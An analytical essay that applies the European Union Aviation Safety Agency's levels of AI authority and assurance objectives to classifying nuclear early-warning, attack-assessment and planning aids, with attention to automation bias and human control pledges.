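# EASA's levels of AI authority as a way to classify nuclear decision aids

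## Nuclear decision aids and EASA's guidance on AI

A nuclear decision aid gives people information, an assessment or a set of options when they have to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way or plan the use of nuclear forces, but a person makes the decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the technical rules for civil aviation in the European Union, has a scale that grades AI systems by how much authority they take over from the people who work with them. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The scale runs from systems that only assist people to systems that decide and act without supervision.

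An AI system that only advises on a possible nuclear attack may have more authority in use than its design gives it. By design it decides nothing, so it seems to belong near the bottom of EASA's levels of authority. But an officer with only a few minutes to decide, and no other way to examine the sensor data, may simply accept what the aid reports. The aid then makes the decision in practice, although its design has not changed. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

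### EASA's documents and their standing

EASA has published its thinking on AI in a string of papers, and they differ a good deal in legal weight.

Version 2.0 of EASA's AI Roadmap, which sets out the agency's vision and programme of work, dates from May 2023, according to a summary that EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The levels come from the Roadmap: Level 1 for assistance to people, Level 2 for teaming between people and AI, and Level 3 for advanced automation. The 2026 summary also lists a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA derived the three main levels from industry forecasts, in which manufacturers expected to begin with assisting functions, move on to teaming and finish with more autonomous machines.

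The Concept Papers are guidance. EASA published Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021 to give applicants an early view of what it might expect of them. Issue 02 added Level 2. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, dates Issue 02 to 6 March 2024. In its foreword, EASA cautions that the text is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and offers it as an aid to preparing approvals until formal rules exist. EASA reports that it already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a particular product when existing rules do not cover a novel feature.

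EASA moved from guidance towards law on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule put out for public comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, written in response to the section of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the NPA was the first of two stages and dealt with assistance and human-AI teaming, which are Levels 1 and 2. The rulemaking is based on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

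EASA's guidance on Level 3 is further behind. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft explores advanced automation, including operations in which the end user (the person who works with the system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller) is remote or absent. Issue 02 deals mainly with models that learn from labelled data. Proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. These additions matter for nuclear planning because a developer who trained a planning aid by having it fight thousands of simulated wars would find little guidance in Issue 02.

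Both documents were still drafts in September 2026. EASA's conference summary from that month still called the third Concept Paper "Proposed". Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the NPA had closed in March, but the agency had yet to publish its responses, and a second proposal, applying the general framework to individual parts of aviation, was still to come. Corry (2026) reported in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that in mid-November, at an air traffic management event in France, EASA moderated discussions on the obstacles to certifying AI and on emerging industry standards such as ED-324.

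None of this binds anyone who builds or runs a nuclear warning system. Issue 02 applies to the domains under the EASA Basic Regulation, the EU law that defines the agency's remit, and that law excludes aircraft on military duty. The rulemaking task lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, all civil, including those on airworthiness, pilot licensing, drones and aerodromes. The new rules are a response to the AI Act, which under Article 2(3) does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France is also the only nuclear-armed state subject to EU law.

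A grade for a missile-warning aid is an inference from EASA's published criteria and does not carry the agency's authority. EASA's worked examples in Issue 02 include visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing, X-ray inspection of parts and detection of debris on runways. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA said it was not seeking to have one regulatory model copied unchanged, and offered "common terminology and oversight questions" instead. One of those questions, whether the role a system's designers expect of the human is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, is especially worth putting to the designers of a nuclear warning centre.

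### From the first sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the decision on nuclear use and transmit orders. This section describes the American system. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes the system's five functions from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, convening the president and advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. The system must balance two demands, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work otherwise.

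The first sign of an attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of missiles. Ground-based radars provide a second, physically different kind of evidence. Planners call this dual phenomenology. They want warning to rest on independent sources so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

Officers then assess the data in a series of conferences over secure links. The early conferences examine the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details and coordinate a response. The links connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre at the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. People decide whether to escalate from one conference to the next, and they have at times decided against it. In November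 1979, a training tape at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set off a false warning of a Soviet strike. Officers held a threat assessment conference, but no missile attack conference followed.

A president who decides to respond chooses a prepared option or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis, and proves his or her identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns the choice into short encrypted messages and sends them by several routes at once, including satellite links and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check that the order is authentic before acting on it.

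Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes. For hypersonic weapons and missiles fired from submarines or from within the region, it may be only minutes. If the president wants to launch before the warheads land, detection, assessment, conference, choice and transmission must all fit within that time, so the time left for deliberation is much shorter than the full warning time. In some crises, however, leaders would have days or weeks, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

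Supporters and opponents of AI in this chain both start from the shortage of time. Hays suggests that if AI made the warning data clearer and more certain, more decision makers could confer for longer. He also records the opposing worry that automated aids at this stage could raise the risk of miscalculation, because machines process data faster than people can exercise the judgement needed to avoid an irreversible mistake. Which effect is greater presumably depends on how commanders use the time saved. For example, an aid that produces an assessment three minutes sooner gives the president three more minutes only if nobody else shortens the schedule to match.

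### Three kinds of aid

Decision aids could enter the chain at three points, each with a different end user. An early warning aid helps a warning officer at a console detect and identify possible missile launches from sensor data, for instance by distinguishing a rocket's heat from that of something harmless. An attack assessment aid helps the officers who brief the conferences judge whether a reported attack is real and determine its size, origin and targets. A planning aid helps planners at Strategic Command generate, compare or revise options for using nuclear forces.

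It is hard to establish from public sources how much of this exists. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Six months earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and had spoken of opportunities to bring it into the architecture of nuclear systems. Shanahan quotes from that testimony, so he presumably reads it as a plan to support the people around the formal procedures. The two accounts are consistent only if supporting a decision does not count as entering the decision procedure, and a grading of authority has to examine that distinction.

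More recent evidence suggests that the nuclear side is adopting AI slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that by June 2026 the Pentagon was giving nuclear AI low priority, though some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in operations against Iran. This makes Shanahan's other claim more pressing. He considers it almost certain that states will put AI into systems adjacent to the nuclear ones, such as surveillance sensors, intelligence tools and conventional planning software, and he warns that leaders may then not know that AI has shaped the information they see. The boundary between nuclear and adjacent systems is already unclear, since the US Air Force alone owns more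 than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so.

The United States has a certification process for NC3, but the directives that govern it are secret. The process was developed for closed systems that engineers could test from end to end, and Hays doubts that it can provide the same assurance once AI tools help to fuse sensor data or support decisions. Outsiders cannot check how the directives address this, but EASA's public scale for aviation at least gives them terms for asking what a given aid may do without a person's approval.

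### What governments have promised

Governments have been fairly clear about who should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of it. The agreement is not binding, but Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it a valuable first step. The US Congress took a similar line in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section names three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that executing a president's decision takes positive human action. All three apply at or after the decision, and the list does not include sensors or assessments.

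An older pledge covers earlier steps in the decision. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Cotton repeated the formula for the United States in his 2025 testimony, with a human "in the loop" for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The pledge therefore extends to advice, but only through the word "informing", and neither the 2022 sentence nor Cotton's specifies what the human must be able to do. Shanahan adds that the 2022 paper does not mention AI, and that the same formula appeared in a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

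An officer in a warning centre might read the aid's conclusion to the conference, or might go back to the infrared data and compare it with the radar returns before reporting. In both cases the officer is "in the loop" and involved in informing the president, so both would satisfy the pledge as worded. EASA, writing about pilots and controllers, has concluded that putting a human in the loop "is not enough". It asks developers to define a workable role for that person, with the training and the means to override the system and recover from its errors.

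## How EASA assigns an AI level

In Issue 02, EASA has the applicant (the company seeking approval) describe the system's role in a fixed order before assigning a level. The applicant first identifies the users and what they will use the system for. It then describes how they will use it, works out which component does what, and finally assigns a level, with reasons that it discusses with the regulator. The level is therefore based on the applicant's description of intended use, written before the system enters service.

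One of the worked examples in Issue 02 is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and a cockpit display shows the pilot the aircraft's position relative to the runway. This is probably the closest of EASA's aviation examples to an early warning aid, since both recognise something in sensor data and report it to a person who has to act.

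### Describing the system

The applicant first lists the end users. For each one, it states their role, their responsibilities, the training and skill they are assumed to have, and whether they will work with the system as part of a team. The end user of the landing system is a pilot in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) who is flying by sight in daylight.

The next step is to identify each end user's goals and high-level tasks. EASA defines a high-level task as a cluster of tasks that serve a goal, described at the highest level at which person and system interact. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, the high-level task is to descend the aircraft, and moving the throttle is only a task within that descent. For the landing system, the high-level task is roughly to find the runway and line up with it.

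The applicant also has to define the system's boundaries, which depend on the branch of aviation. On board an aircraft, a system is a set of related items that together perform a function. In air traffic management, the legal definition includes procedures and people as well as equipment. A nuclear warning centre is more like an air traffic control room than a cockpit instrument, so an assessor applying the method there would probably have to describe the officers and their checklists too, even though the level applies only to the AI.

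The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes from the end user's point of view how people will work with the system. It contains scenarios, the division of tasks between person and system, and the conditions in which the system should function. EASA wants the scenarios to include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. It also wants representatives of the end users to take part in the design. Boeing, which is developing an experimental system that taxis an airliner around an airport, consulted a human performance expert and a representative user, and turned their advice into requirements.

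The landing system's concept of operations limits it to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. The system detects the runways in view, and the pilot selects one or relies on a choice preset from the flight plan. Once the final descent begins, the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path, sideways and vertically. The engineering reports behind the example mainly cover the version that only displays guidance, though they also discuss connecting the system to an autopilot.

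Finally, the applicant breaks the system into functions and allocates each one to a component. This step shows which components contain machine learning. The landing system's four main functions are detecting a runway, giving guidance to land on it, monitoring itself and exchanging data with the aircraft. The neural network performs only two of the many sub-functions, locating the runway in an image and computing its geometry. The camera, the display and conventional software do the rest.

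### Functions and authority

To sort functions by type, EASA turned to an older piece of research on human factors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work off their hands. Their model follows the stages by which people process information, and it has four functions:

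- information acquisition, which means sensing and registering data;
- information analysis, which involves working memory and inference;
- decision-making, or selecting from among alternatives;
- action implementation, or carrying out the choice.

In the American warning chain, a satellite acquires information by registering heat, and an officer analyses it by inferring that the heat comes from a missile. Choosing whether to call a conference is a decision, and connecting the participants is an action.

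Each function can have anything from a little automation to a lot. The HARVIS research project later used the model to build a scale that separates automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function. EASA adopted this distinction, then divided the automatic functions further by how much control the end user keeps over them.

Authority enters the scheme here. The power to decide without the other party's approval can lie with the person, with the system or partly with each, and EASA names four arrangements:

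- Under directed automation, the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The end user has full authority.
- Under supervised automation, the end user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions fairly independently while the two maintain a shared picture of the situation. The end user has partial authority.
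- Under safeguarded automation, the end user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert. This is limited authority, although the concept of operations may let the person return to partial or full authority as events unfold.
- Under non-supervised automation, no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

All of these definitions concern what the end user is able to do. A pilot who could cross-check every decision but never does still has full authority under this wording. The definitions therefore allow assigned authority to differ from authority in use.

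EASA's classification table combines the functions with these arrangements. In paraphrase, it reads as follows.

| AI level | What the system contributes to the high-level task | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps a person choose between courses of action | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Decides under the person's direction and acts automatically | Full |
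| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with no supervision | Not applicable |

The person's authority is listed as "full" at levels 1A, 1B and 2A, so it cannot distinguish between the levels where most decision aids would fall. At Level 1, the person has full authority almost by definition, because the system only supports them and cannot make decisions. EASA specifies what a person must be able to check and override, but only for automatic functions. An assessor could therefore classify a missile-warning aid as 1A without asking whether the officer has any way to examine the sensor data. EASA addresses such questions in its objectives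 for explainability and human factors, which apply after the level is assigned.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

Level 1A covers every way of improving the information a person receives, including sorting it, combining it and predicting what comes next. A system moves up to 1B when it supports the choice of a course of action, even if there are few alternatives. EASA's example is an aid that listens to air traffic control, identifies the radio frequency the controller has just read out and suggests it to the pilot, who can accept or correct it. EASA notes a risk that pilots will become complacent and rely too much on the suggestion, but it records this under the safety assessment, so it does not affect the level.

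EASA states that a system can also be level 1B if it presents only some of the possible alternatives. The agency treats this as support because the pilot still makes the final selection. This rule is generous, since removing an option before the pilot sees it closely resembles making a decision without the pilot's approval, which is how EASA defines authority.

EASA can assign the same type of calculation to level 1A or 1B. It names prediction as a 1A function, and it gives 1A to a neural network that improves forecasts of aircraft trajectories. But in an aid for spacing aircraft on their way to the runway, it lists trajectory prediction under support to decision-making, at 1B. The level presumably depends on what controllers do with the result. A forecast that feeds many later calculations informs people in a general way, while one that sets the gap between two arriving aircraft comes close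 to recommending an action.

Developers grading their own tools can easily miss that a person makes every decision at both 1A and 1B. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to propose hazards for safety analysts to consider. The paper places HaGen at 1A because experts review every output and no decision passes to the model, but this is equally compatible with 1B. The grade may well be right, since the tool widens the range of hazards that an analyst explores. A better argument for 1A is that HaGen does not help the analyst choose between courses of action.

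A 1B system supports a decision, whereas a 2A system decides and acts automatically. EASA's example is an aircraft reaching decision height, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the approach. A 2A system decides whether to land or climb away, and then does it. The pilot monitors it throughout and can climb away even if the system has decided to land.

The two halves of Level 2 differ in how person and system work together. At 2A they cooperate, which means that the system helps the end user reach the end user's own goal and follows a division of tasks laid down in advance. At 2B they collaborate. They share a goal and a picture of the situation, and they can change who does what in real time. (EASA concedes that a machine has only a "situation representation", and uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.)

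EASA distinguishes the tasks a system may ever receive (the allocation scheme) from the tasks it has at a given moment (the allocation pattern). A system that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, thrust and autopilot. It might handle only speed while cruising, but also the flaps and thrust during the climb. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The designers also set the pattern in advance at 2A, while at 2B it can change during the flight.

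When EASA wrote Issue 02, most of the applications industry proposed were Level 1, and the agency knew of no real Level 2 system that illustrated all of its new guidance. A task force of its scientific committee therefore invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single human pilot. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails during the descent into Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot's condition, and depending on what it detects, it may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to air traffic control. EASA classifies it as Level 2B because it shares goals with the pilot, can redistribute tasks and has some authority to make decisions.

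At Level 2, the end user must be able to intervene in everything the system decides or does. At Level 3A, the end user can intervene only where safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The operator cannot follow each drone's decisions and does not need to approve them. The only test in Issue 02 that separates 3A from 3B is whether an end user is present in the operation.

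### Rules for choosing the level

Applicants should follow four rules when choosing a level. When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. A system that performs several functions gets the highest level that its full capability reaches. The applicant should classify the high-level task as a whole, without splitting it into small pieces. The level applies only to the system that contains machine learning, not to tasks that people perform alone or to systems without machine learning.

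EASA gives a system the highest level among its functions. Proxima, for example, gathers data (1A), configures the aircraft automatically (2A), and handles communication and manages failures (2B), so the whole system is 2B.

The rule against splitting tasks, by contrast, guards against assigning too high a level. The neural network in the landing system identifies which part of an image is a runway, and the pilot neither approves nor supervises that step. Classified alone, the step might look like non-supervised automation. EASA warns that splitting tasks this way can make the level too high by counting functions that the end user was never meant to oversee. The pilot's task is to land the aircraft, and the network provides information for that task.

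EASA calls the resulting level static. It reflects the most that the system can do and stays the same throughout a flight, even though the degree of automation in use may vary. EASA describes the level as a common reference that helps to decide which assurance objectives apply.

Boeing's taxiing system is somewhat hard to classify under these rules. The system listens to the ground controller's instructions, reads them back over the radio and plans a route. Once the crew has confirmed the route, it drives the aircraft, and it stops for obstacles, follows them or steers around them. The crew can override it at any time, except for the read-back, which goes out without separate human approval. According to the example in EASA's paper, this exception leaves the crew with only partial authority, which is the mark of 2B. The example still classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that a system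 belongs at the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few features of a higher level should not raise it.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the highest level applies. The read-back matters because the controller relies on it to catch a misunderstanding. One could defend the grade by arguing that the read-back is a small step within taxiing and that grading it separately would be slicing the task too finely, but the example does not include that argument. An assessor of a nuclear aid would do better to apply the written rule. A best-fit grade could hide a single automatic function in a system that otherwise only advises, such as an alert that goes to the next command post without an officer's approval.

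### The landing system's grade

EASA assigns the landing system level 1A, explaining that it provides only additional, advisory information and does not suggest actions or decisions. In the model's terms, it supports information analysis. The pilot compares the display with the view outside and flies the aircraft.

The list of functions complicates this because, under self-monitoring, it includes a signal that tells the pilot when to abort a landing. Continuing and aborting are two alternatives, and EASA says that two are enough for 1B. If the signal counts as advice to abort, the rule on full capability would seem to put the whole system at 1B. EASA could reply that the signal only warns about the quality of the guidance, which would be consistent with the system switching off its outputs when uncertainty is high. It could also reply that conventional software produces the signal, but this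 argument is weaker because the software belongs to the same AI-based subsystem as the network. The justification for 1A does not mention the function.

The same difficulty would be greater for an early warning aid, because an alert about a possible launch can both give information and prompt someone to follow a procedure.

EASA expects that connecting the landing system to an autopilot would probably raise it to Level 2 or higher, even if the camera and network stayed the same. Despite its low level, even the display-only version can contribute to failures that aviation rules class as hazardous, one step below catastrophic.

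### When the person decides and the machine acts

Issue 02 is ambiguous about how to classify systems that carry out a decision after a person has made it. In its overview of the levels, EASA writes that at Level 1 "all actions are implemented by the end user", and its detailed guidance on 1B likewise has the end user alone carrying out the selected action. But in a note directly below that guidance, EASA allows the AI-based system to act automatically at Level 1, depending on the concept of operations, and says this does not affect the grade. In its guidance on 2A, EASA then includes systems that automatically implement a course of action "even when the decision is taken by the end user".

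EASA's examples also assign different levels to two aids, although in both cases a person decides and a machine acts. An aid that suggests a radio frequency is 1B, even if it sends the frequency straight to the radio once the pilot accepts it. EASA adds only that this version needs a different level of assessment from one in which the pilot tunes the radio by hand. An assistant that sets up the aircraft for its approach after the pilot has decided to begin it is 2A.

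One possible explanation is that conventional equipment tunes the radio, so the action falls outside the part that receives a level. That would fit the rule on grading only the AI-based system, but the note explicitly refers to automatic action by the AI-based system. Another possible explanation is the number of steps. Setting a frequency is one step that the pilot has just seen and approved, whereas preparing for an approach involves a series of steps that the system carries out. EASA's phrase "course of actions" gives this reading some support, but the agency does not say how many steps count as a course.

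More recent wording leans towards the stricter reading. In its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says Level 2 covers "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight", so automatic action is enough for Level 2 even if a person made the decision. The instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt leads to the same result. On a cautious reading, a nuclear aid that raised an alert status or sent a message as soon as an officer pressed "accept" would be 2A.

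### What changes with the 2026 material

The September 2026 paper adds Level 0 below the existing scale, for AI that has no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA attributes all four levels to its Roadmap, although in Issue 02 it counted only three there. Under Issue 02, a system that gathered or analysed information would have been at least Level 1A, so Level 0 now covers some systems that would have been 1A.

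The network that improves trajectory forecasts is a borderline case between Level 0 and Level 1A because its connection to decisions is indirect. Its estimates of how fast aircraft will climb and descend feed into the flight paths that Europe's air traffic network manager calculates, roughly 300 million of them a day. Controllers and airline dispatchers use the finished paths and may never deal with the network directly. In Issue 02, EASA acknowledged that people and machines make decisions based on these paths, but considered the connection indirect enough for 1A. The network stays at 1A if an indirect connection counts as a link to decision-making, but could otherwise drop to Level 0.

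The same would be true of a model that cleaned up infrared data before a warning officer saw them. The cautious classification is 1A, again because of the rule on doubtful cases. Shanahan's concern that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see applies especially to components that nobody interacts with directly.

Issue 02 only sketched Level 3, the top of the scale. EASA described 3A as operation under an end user's remote monitoring and 3B as operation without an end user, and left the guidance for later. EASA addresses both in Proposed Issue 03.

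A remote overseer relies on a communications link and the system's alerts to know when to step in. If there is no end user, any oversight during the operation has to be delegated to people outside it or to a separate monitoring system. Responsibility then becomes harder to assign. In Issue 02, EASA considered accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice but said that Level 3 would need special consideration. Two years later, EASA's list of questions for authorities to raise still included who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. A nuclear system at Level 3 would no longer be a decision aid in the ordinary sense, because it would decide unless someone stopped it.

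The addition of logic- and knowledge-based (symbolic) AI may matter more for nuclear planning than either end of the scale. Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning, so an expert system that recommended options from written rules would have no level, however much planners relied on it. Waller's slides list expert systems, search methods and optimisation methods as logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and also include hybrids that combine these with machine learning.

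If EASA keeps that scope in the final text, a planning aid that ranks options with an optimiser and learns nothing from data could also need a level. However, EASA does not intend to include all conventional software. In Issue 02, it said that it was not targeting rule-based algorithms it had already certified, and that it would draw a boundary for each approach. That boundary determines whether a planning aid built from rules and optimisers has an AI level.

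## What developers must show at each level

Once an applicant has settled on an AI level, EASA combines it with an assurance level to decide what evidence the applicant must produce. The assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component, and it rises with the harm a failure could cause. In airborne systems it runs from A, the most demanding, to D. On a large airliner, level A normally applies to failures that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft, and level D to minor ones, such as slightly more work for the crew. Air traffic management uses its own numbered scales.

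In Issue 02, EASA lists about 130 objectives and gives the lowest AI level at which each one applies. For each assurance level, it also states whether the applicant must meet the objective, must meet it with an independent check, or may choose whether to meet it.

The assurance level, which reflects the damage an error could cause, determines how much rigour the developer must show, however little the system decides. EASA calls the AI level, which describes who decides, "rather independent" of criticality, and says a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. The visual landing system, for example, is only Level 1A but can contribute to hazardous failures.

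EASA appears to be keeping this arrangement in its draft rules, NPA 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency says the draft classifies systems by their authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion, "as with classical systems".

### The four building blocks

EASA groups the objectives into four building blocks. It requires a full trustworthiness analysis for every application, and adjusts the depth of the other three blocks (AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation) to the two grades.

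For the trustworthiness analysis, developers describe and classify the system, then assess its safety, information security and ethics. Aviation companies already had to assess safety and security, and EASA keeps the same principles and adds guidance specific to AI. The safety assessment determines the assurance level. The ethics assessment includes the risks that users will rely too much on the system or lose the skills they need to work without it.

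AI assurance concerns how developers built the model. Engineers can check conventional software by tracing its code back to written requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training. EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training, which it calls learning assurance. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model must work, collects data that represent them, and divides the data into separate sets for training, validation and testing. It must then put bounds on how well the model will perform on data it has never seen, and show that small changes or adverse conditions do not upset its output. Finally, it checks that the model behaves the same way after engineers have converted it to run on the hardware used in operation. AI assurance also includes equipment to record what the system did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

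The human factors block deals with the end user. It covers explanations, teamwork between person and system, speech and gestures, and what happens when either makes a mistake.

EASA added safety risk mitigation because it expects that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. The applicant reviews the uncertainty that remains after the other blocks and decides whether the system needs another layer of protection. For example, a monitor could check the model's output and switch to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. Such protection is more likely to be necessary when the AI level or criticality is high. EASA lets applicants use the extra layer to make up for gaps in explainability or learning assurance, but not for an incomplete safety, security or ethics assessment.

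This kind of protection is harder to build for missile warning than for landing. A pilot can look out of the window and see that the displayed runway is in the wrong place. A monitor on a missile-warning classifier could check that the incoming data look normal, but catching a wrong answer would require knowing whether there had been a launch, which is what the classifier is meant to determine.

### What each level adds

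Many of the objectives that matter most for a decision aid begin at a particular AI level. The examples below follow EASA's explanatory text.

| AI level | Examples of objectives that begin here |
|---|---|
| 1A | Assess the safety of the system (SA-01); ensure that it creates no risk of over-reliance (ET-02) |
| 1B | Give explanations that let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12); provide more detail on request (EXP-16) |
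| 2A | Have the system ask the user to cross-check a decision when procedures require validation (HF-04) |
| 2B | Support shared situation awareness (HF-03); let the system and the user change who does which task (HF-09) |

EASA requires no special explanations at level 1A. It reasons that a 1A system will not change how the end user works, so the existing rules for designing displays are enough. One of its examples is an improved cockpit display of nearby aircraft. This approach is reasonable if the user has another way to get the same information, which is less certain in a warning centre.

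Explanations become an objective at Level 1B, because the user now has to decide what to do with a suggestion. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person can use it to assess the decision or action. The explanation might include where the data came from, which features of the situation the system took into account, and what trade-offs it made. For example, a planning aid could show that an option ranks first because it is quick to execute, although it would kill more people than the option below it.

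EASA lets applicants vary the amount of detail in explanations. A novice may need more than an expert, and someone in a hurry needs less. EASA also observes that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations. This could become circular, since users who see fewer reasons have fewer chances to discover that their trust was misplaced.

EASA's guidance on when to give explanations fits nuclear warning poorly. EASA writes that in a time-critical situation the end user will neither need nor benefit from an explanation in real time, and it allows the explanation to come afterwards. That suits a pilot avoiding a collision, who should turn before learning why. But an officer who has to tell a conference whether an attack is real needs the reasons before reporting. EASA does ask applicants to consider the user's needs as well as the time available, and an assessor of a nuclear aid should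 give those needs much more weight than the general remark about time-critical situations.

At 2A, the system itself makes some decisions, so the user needs a chance to stop them. EASA models the objective on the practice in cockpits and control rooms of having a second person confirm certain actions. The system has to give feedback early enough for the end user to double-check or veto what it is about to do. (In a general note, EASA ties the whole group of teaming objectives to 2B, but its guidance on this one names 2A.)

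Many of the objectives added at 2B require the machine to have specific collaborative abilities. For example, it should revise its representation of the situation when the end user asks. Under HF-07, it should also detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation, then alert and help them.

HF-07 could be dangerous in a warning centre. A system that rates an alert as well founded may classify an officer's doubt as a poor decision. If it then pushed the officer to accept the alert, it would weaken the scepticism that human review is supposed to provide. EASA's objective on suggesting better strategies requires a 2B system to accept the user's rejection of a proposal. A nuclear developer would need to apply the same restraint to HF-07.

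ET-02, the objective against over-reliance, is part of the ethics assessment. It should apply even at level 1A, because EASA requires the full trustworthiness analysis for every application. The applicant has to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". Hardly any useful system could meet this literally, because people tend to stop checking something that is nearly always right. An applicant would presumably show instead that it had looked for the risk and reduced it.

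According to Waller's slides, EASA plans to move the over-reliance objective from the ethics assessment to the human factors block. The move makes sense, but Issue 02 requires no dedicated human factors guidance at level 1A. If EASA kept that exemption, the objective might no longer apply to the aids with the least authority, even though an officer can rely too much on a 1A display just as easily as on a recommendation.

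### The limit on critical machine learning

More objectives apply as the assurance level rises, and EASA does not yet accept machine learning at the highest levels. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept models trained on labelled data only if no item in the AI component is at level A or B, and models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D or the lowest air traffic equivalents. It also forbids developers to reduce the assurance level of items inside an AI component, even when an independent system performs the same function.

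EASA says it set this limit because it has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and because nobody has yet settled on an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at high criticality. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

The limit is stricter for air traffic systems on the ground than for systems on board aircraft. On the ground, EASA excludes the two highest of the four software assurance levels, even though its table of objectives groups the second-highest with level C, which it accepts on board aircraft. EASA does not explain the difference. The ground limit is probably the better comparison for a missile-warning centre, which resembles an air traffic control room.

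Research on certification broadly supports a limit around this point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that developers can fit machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. It concludes that standard verification is insufficient at higher levels. Testing on samples cannot establish that a model is right across a very large range of inputs, and tools that prove properties of neural networks mathematically become too slow as the networks grow.

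Christensen and colleagues also show a way around the problem for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers can calculate the best advice for each combination of positions and movements in advance, but the resulting table is too large for the computers on board. A neural network can compress the table, with some errors. The researchers checked the network's answer against every entry and stored the corrections in a small second table, which the system searches before using the network. The network alone reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries correctly, and the combined system reproduced all of them. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

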